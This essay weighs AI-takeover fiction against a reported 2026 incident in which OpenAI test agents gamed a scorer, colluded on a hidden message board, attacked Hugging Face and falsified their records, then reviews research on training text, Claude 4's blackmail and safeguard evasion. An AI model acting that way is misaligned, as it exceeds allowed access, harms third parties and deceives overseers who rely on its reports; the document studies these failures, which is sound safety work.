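Yudkowsky saw the proof as a warning. He said people had named the hypothesis in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and he compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of enriched uranium. The hypothesis also appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where an AI that has to prove it turns the solar system into computing material for the task. That example is about a harmless-sounding goal that leads to disaster, and it doesn't imply that an AI becomes dangerous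 once it can find the proof. Williams, by contrast, describes the possibility that the skill needed for such a proof doesn't carry over to much outside mathematics and coding, and that AI may solve the hardest problems there while struggling to plan a wedding.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 is worth comparing more closely with Sable's escape. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face over several days. OpenAI let in three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote along the way.

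OpenAI had started a large cybersecurity test and meant to keep the agents separate. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed that other agents were running at the same time, and set up an unauthorised message board. In about five days, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

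Much of this resembles the Sable story. Agents that were supposed to work alone divided up large projects among themselves. One handed out so many assignments that nine of thirty agents the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts.

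Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did so to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, a motive nothing like Sable's. They already had a general way to produce the right answers, but from reading about the test, they had come to believe that the scorer would also check *how* they got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by handing in their answers, without attacking Hugging Face.

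The agents' false records were also meant for the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Sable, by contrast, hides from its makers because it wants to get away from them. Sable also thinks as one enormous mind in a private code of numbers, while these were separate agents that wrote out much of their reasoning in words. The investigators could form a view of the agents' motives only because they could read that reasoning.

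The investigation had limits. OpenAI decided which days and questions it covered, and could remove information that wasn't public. It did not cover the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the attack. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behavior.

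The incident fits *AI 2027* better than it fits the Sable story. Like the real agents, Agent-4 puts success at its tasks ahead of most other rules. Many of the real agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their assignment and joined in anyway. But in *AI 2027* the public hears nothing until someone leaks the memo, whereas outsiders published a long report on the real attack within two months.

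Cotra was more alarmed after the investigation than before it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says she had expected a few agents to steal answer keys, but not the scale, the messages, the self-sacrifice or the tampering with records. Compared with the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier, the incident feels to her more than halfway to an AI takeover. She accepts that the agents weren't playing a long game, but believes they easily could have done so had they been trying to fool human investigators rather than a scoring program. She may be right, but the investigation could only study how the agents behaved with the aim they had.

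### Why a resemblance is weak evidence

An event supports a theory only to the extent that the theory made it more likely than rival theories did. Several rival theories predicted something like the July incident. Researchers had known for years that AIs trained to get high scores will cheat to get them. One commenter on Cotra's essay preferred this simpler reading, in which the system is just trying very hard to finish the task, and messages and concealment happen to help. Another blamed OpenAI's precautions and asked why the company hadn't run its tests on fully disconnected machines. A security engineer could have predicted trouble on those grounds without knowing about Sable.

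To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reader gives a 20 percent chance to the theory that current training produces AIs with secret long-term aims, and 80 percent to the theory that it produces AIs that chase scores. The reader thinks a big rule-breaking incident by the end of 2026 was 90 percent likely on the first theory and 60 percent likely on the second. News of the incident should raise the first theory from 20 percent to about 27. The reader then learns that the agents mostly wanted to know how the test was scored. If that motive was 20 percent likely on the first theory and 80 percent likely on the second, the first theory drops to about 9 percent, lower than where it started.

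The answer depends on the figures chosen. A reader who thinks secretly ambitious AIs would also care a lot about passing their tests would lower the probability of the first theory by much less. People who believe the Sable story can reply that score-chasing is dangerous enough on its own, since it led 700 agents to attack a company. That is a good reason to worry about AI, but it supports a different story from the one in the book.

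People also tend to notice what a story got right and forget the rest. A reader who wants Sable to have come true can point to cooperating agents, falsified records, a break-in and the Riemann hypothesis. A sceptic can point to the published proof, the readable reasoning, the petty motive and the absence of anything like parallel scaling or a pandemic. Both would be choosing their examples after the event. Yudkowsky and Soares never offered the details as predictions, so counting matches and mismatches can't settle whether the story came true.

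The writers of *AI 2027* committed to figures in advance, so they had to mark themselves down on China and on OpenBrain's lead. Many sceptics rejected at least one of its predictions, that AI would noticeably speed up AI research by the end of 2026. If METR's estimate holds up, it is far better evidence for *AI 2027* than the July break-in is for either story, because few rival accounts gave reason to expect such a result and the *AI 2027* team itself had come to think it very unlikely.

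### A real incident in front of focus groups

The break-in may have done more to persuade people than to settle any theoretical question. Engagious looked for the most effective way to argue for AI safety rules in two rounds of focus groups in 2026, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. It held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were dial tests, in which people typically turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

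The first script asked people to worry about catastrophe because the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Details of the Hugging Face incident came out before the second round, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

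After hearing the account, participants began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*. As the firm points out, the new script had itself brought up science fiction and Hollywood. The script may therefore have prompted these references, so they don't establish that films had prepared participants to understand the news.

We can't tell from these results how much of the change was due to the incident. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the two scripts, and the two rounds took place weeks apart, while the story was developing. The firm had also rewritten other parts of the script, for example replacing a weak line about AI making people dumber with a more successful one about AI being dehumanising. It doesn't say how many people took part. Still, the results are a good reason to run an experiment, and they fit what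 happened in Congress, where a real test and a real resignation made more of an impression than any scenario.

The focus groups also didn't compare the incident with fiction, since the first script relied on famous people's opinions rather than a story. Calling a story fact or fiction generally made no difference to Green and Brock's readers, but they already knew that murders like the one in the story happen. The people in the focus groups doubted that an AI could do the kind of thing the incident involved, and a true account can remove that doubt in a way that an invented one can't. A fair test would give some people the real account, some the same events as part of a scenario, and some the executives' warnings, and question all of them again a month later.

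A campaign may not need to persuade people of catastrophic risks. In the July round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about such risks. The policies included emergency shutdown switches and compulsory incident reporting. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

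People also turn real incidents into stories when they retell them. The firm's summary describes an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox", hacked others and engaged in deception. Each part is defensible, but the summary reduces 1,200 agents to one model and leaves out that the deception was mostly aimed at a scoring program. The result sounds a lot like Sable. Someone who hears only this version and thinks of *The Terminator* will probably imagine a machine that wanted its freedom, and won't learn that hundreds of agents broke into a company to find out how a test was marked.

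## Whether stories about misaligned AI affect the models trained on them

The focus groups that heard about the Hugging Face attack thought of *The Terminator*. OpenAI had almost certainly trained the agents behind the attack on text about the film, because companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including many stories about AIs turning on people. Some researchers worry that these stories teach models how an AI is supposed to behave.

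Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. In *post-training*, developers reward it for answering helpfully and solving problems. If someone tells a model that it is an AI and that an engineer is about to switch it off, the model may resist, because it has learned to continue text plausibly and in most stories that begin this way the AI resists. Gwern used this idea as a plot in 2022. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a more formal version, in which a model learns many characters during pretraining, and post-training brings out one of them and refines it into the assistant.

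Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, named the problem *self-fulfilling misalignment* in March 2025. He hypothesised that a model may pick up bad goals from its training text, for example from essays predicting that advanced AIs will have them. The hypothesis applies to essays and research papers as much as to fiction. Turner had noticed that real AI misbehaviour looked suspiciously like what people had predicted online. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he saw three possible reasons: the writers were right, researchers find only what they look for, or the writing caused the behaviour. He thought the mechanism was probably real but still called the problem "pretty hypothetical".

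Models can learn to behave in ways that their training data only describes. In one experiment reported in Transformer, researchers trained a model on text stating that a company named Latent AI makes a chatbot named Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic. While training Claude 4, the company found that the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from transcripts that Anthropic had published as research, and the company had to take extra steps to stop this.

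### Pretraining with more and less text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) reported the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and about 550 billion tokens of training text. One model got ordinary text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to filter out about 9 percent of the text, removing most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two got ordinary text plus roughly 1 percent of invented documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions, with the AIs behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's. Language models wrote these documents as research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots.

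The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each with one aligned answer and one misaligned answer. Claude had written the questions based on works on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one question, based on the scene in which Agent-4 designs its successor, the model chooses whether to make its own successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model.

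The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers on the 2,671 questions that the invented documents covered. The last column shows the results for the same models after post-training, when the researchers also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The fourth row is from another experiment, in which the documents appeared only in the last tenth of pretraining.

| Text about AI | After pretraining | After post-training |
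|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added only near the end | 67% | 42% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 9% |

The documents about good AIs helped by far the most, even on 1,503 questions that none of the documents covered, where misaligned answers fell from 40 percent to 6 percent. Adding documents about bad AIs throughout made no difference on those questions. Yet after post-training, the model that got them throughout behaved better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. When the documents about bad AIs came late, though, the harm lasted, and nobody has a good explanation for all of these results.

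The 45 percent for ordinary text is less alarming than it sounds, because a model answering at random would get 50. A small model that often picks whichever answer comes first will also score close to 50, because the researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text showed this bias most strongly, which may explain some of the gap between 45 and 31 percent but can't explain the 67 or the 9.

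### Does the effect reach real behaviour?

A model's answers to questions about betrayal may not show whether it would betray anyone. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about good AIs, another on 230,000 about bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems. None received safety training, which might have hidden a difference between them.

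On the questions from the earlier study, the versions still differed in the expected order, but by less. In conversation tests, the "good" and "bad" versions mostly behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. The "good" version was less inclined to blackmail, but the "bad" one did better on a test of concern for people's well-being. When the models worked as agents, they did not differ significantly overall. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment, whether its AI is good or bad, may make the subject more noticeable to a model. If that is right, a story about a treacherous AI could do some good, although the company calls its experiments preliminary.

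Two months later Anthropic gave fiction much more of the blame. Claude 4 had blackmailed an invented executive in the test that Congress heard about, and the company wrote on X that the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026).

The research behind that statement is more careful. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail: safety training had accidentally encouraged it, other training had, or safety training had not adequately covered situations like the test. They now think this gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the test Claude was working on its own with access to email. They argue that because Claude had little training for such a situation, it treated the test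 as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude behaved worse when the researchers gave it a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was partly playing a different character.

The link to fiction is the weakest part of this explanation. The researchers say that Claude "most likely" got its expectations from science fiction, but they didn't test this by training a model without science fiction. To test a remedy, they had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's values. Training on these stories together with documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many were about difficult conversations. In another experiment, the improvement from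 the constitution documents lasted through later training.

However, good stories might improve a model even if bad stories had never harmed it, so the improvement doesn't show what caused the misbehaviour. Other kinds of text also worked. Training on three million tokens of chats in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the misbehaviour without any fiction. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the test, according to The Next Web (2026). Stories can't be the only reason, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 itself on situations much like the ones in the test.

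Tice and colleagues also rewrote classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* to give the hero a loyal and cheerful AI companion, then trained a model on the new versions. This helped much less than their short documents about AIs making dangerous choices. They suspect that too much of a novel is about scenery and other characters, or that their small model couldn't apply the lessons to a setting as different as a data centre. Anthropic used larger models, and its stories explained why the AI acted as it did. Those explanations may be what matters. When Anthropic trained Claude on examples of an AI merely declining to misbehave, misbehaviour fell only from 22 percent to 15, but when the examples included more ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3. Still, Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what a story needs to work.

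### Write less, filter, or write something better

Some readers of *AI 2027* told its writers that they shouldn't have published it because it might help cause what it warned about. The AI Futures Project team replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training shapes a model far more than pretraining does, since Claude behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and not like the Terminator. In an Anthropic experiment that the team discusses, fake documents reporting that Claude cheats on its tasks made Claude cheat more, but fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect. The team expects training on hard problems to matter increasingly and to produce AIs that care about succeeding. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this expectation quite well.

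One reader objected that a model may still fall back on characters from pretraining in situations its post-training didn't cover. Anthropic later concluded something similar about the blackmail. The team's argument is therefore more reassuring about everyday use than about unfamiliar crises, where most stories about losing control of AI are set.

The team's better argument is that companies should be the ones to act, because they decide what goes into their training data. They can leave out *AI 2027*, whereas no one can stop the whole world from writing about dangerous machines. The AI Futures Project compares relying on authors' silence to getting into a self-driving car whose destination depends on everything people have ever written, then begging them never to mention Death Valley. Turner also wants to change how companies train AI, and doesn't want pessimists to stop sharing their opinions.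 He accepts that public discussion will do some harm if the effect is strong and companies do nothing about it. But the fault would then lie mainly with the companies, which would have known about the problem and been able to fix it.

Filtering is the most obvious thing for developers to try, but in the pretraining experiment it helped much less than adding good examples. A model that knows nothing about misalignment would also be less useful to the people studying it. A science fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article thought the whole approach mistaken, because fictional AIs resist being switched off to protect their goals, and a sufficiently capable real AI would work out that reason without reading fiction. The case for filtering technical descriptions of how developers monitor their models is stronger. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues that an AI without them would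 have to work out for itself how to get past the safeguards, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice.

Companies could also keep the dark stories and label them as bad, so that the model learns what they contain and that it shouldn't imitate them. Transformer reports that a filter has to catch roughly 90 percent of the harmful text to work, while a model trained with labels can learn to recognise bad stories that nobody labelled.

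The remaining option is to supply better stories. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) complains that people have told their machines thousands of frightening tales about AI. Those tales can't be replaced, but adding to them takes fairly little effort and only slightly reduces a model's abilities. Tice and colleagues found that their extra documents lowered a model's scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, and a group named Hyperstition gave them hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs for some of their experiments. In many of the documents that worked best, the AI considers doing something terrible and decides against it. Writers of such stories would have to understand the temptations in *AI 2027* fairly well.

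### How much one famous story could matter

The filter in the pretraining experiment removed about 46 billion tokens without separating novels from news reports, safety research or forum arguments, so the drop from 45 to 31 percent can't be credited to fiction, let alone to any one work. One copy of a long scenario, at 50,000 tokens, would make up about a millionth of what the filter removed. Even if reviews, summaries and arguments about the scenario added a thousand times its length, the total would be only about 0.1 percent. The added documents about bad AIs were as long as 110,000 such scenarios, and spreading them through pretraining raised misaligned answers by six percentage points.

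Timing also matters. A tenth as much text had a larger effect when it came near the end of pretraining. Resemblance seems to matter too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when researchers trained models on 6,000 stories about people, the assistant took on traits mainly from the characters most like itself. A model that does research in a data centre has more in common with Agent-4 than with an armed robot. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has warned that the problem may become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman, because writing about superhuman AI is much bleaker. There is also less of it, so *AI 2027* and the Sable story make up a larger share. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that if its scenario proved eerily accurate, a future AI might recognise itself in it.

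Neither *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* nor *AI 2027* can explain Claude's blackmail, the best-known case so far. Congress was discussing the blackmail in June 2025, three months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. *AI 2027* appeared only weeks before Anthropic released Claude 4, almost certainly too late for its pretraining. If stories were to blame, they were older ones, together with decades of discussion of them. The clearest example of a model copying a particular text involves Anthropic's own research transcripts, which described Claude by name.

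Turner has suggested measuring the influence of a single work by adding a summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to a large body of training text and checking whether the model's picture of itself changes. The same test would work for *AI 2027*. One copy among hundreds of billions of tokens would probably have no detectable effect, but a company could repeat the test with the text placed near the end of pretraining, where the documents about bad AIs did the most harm.
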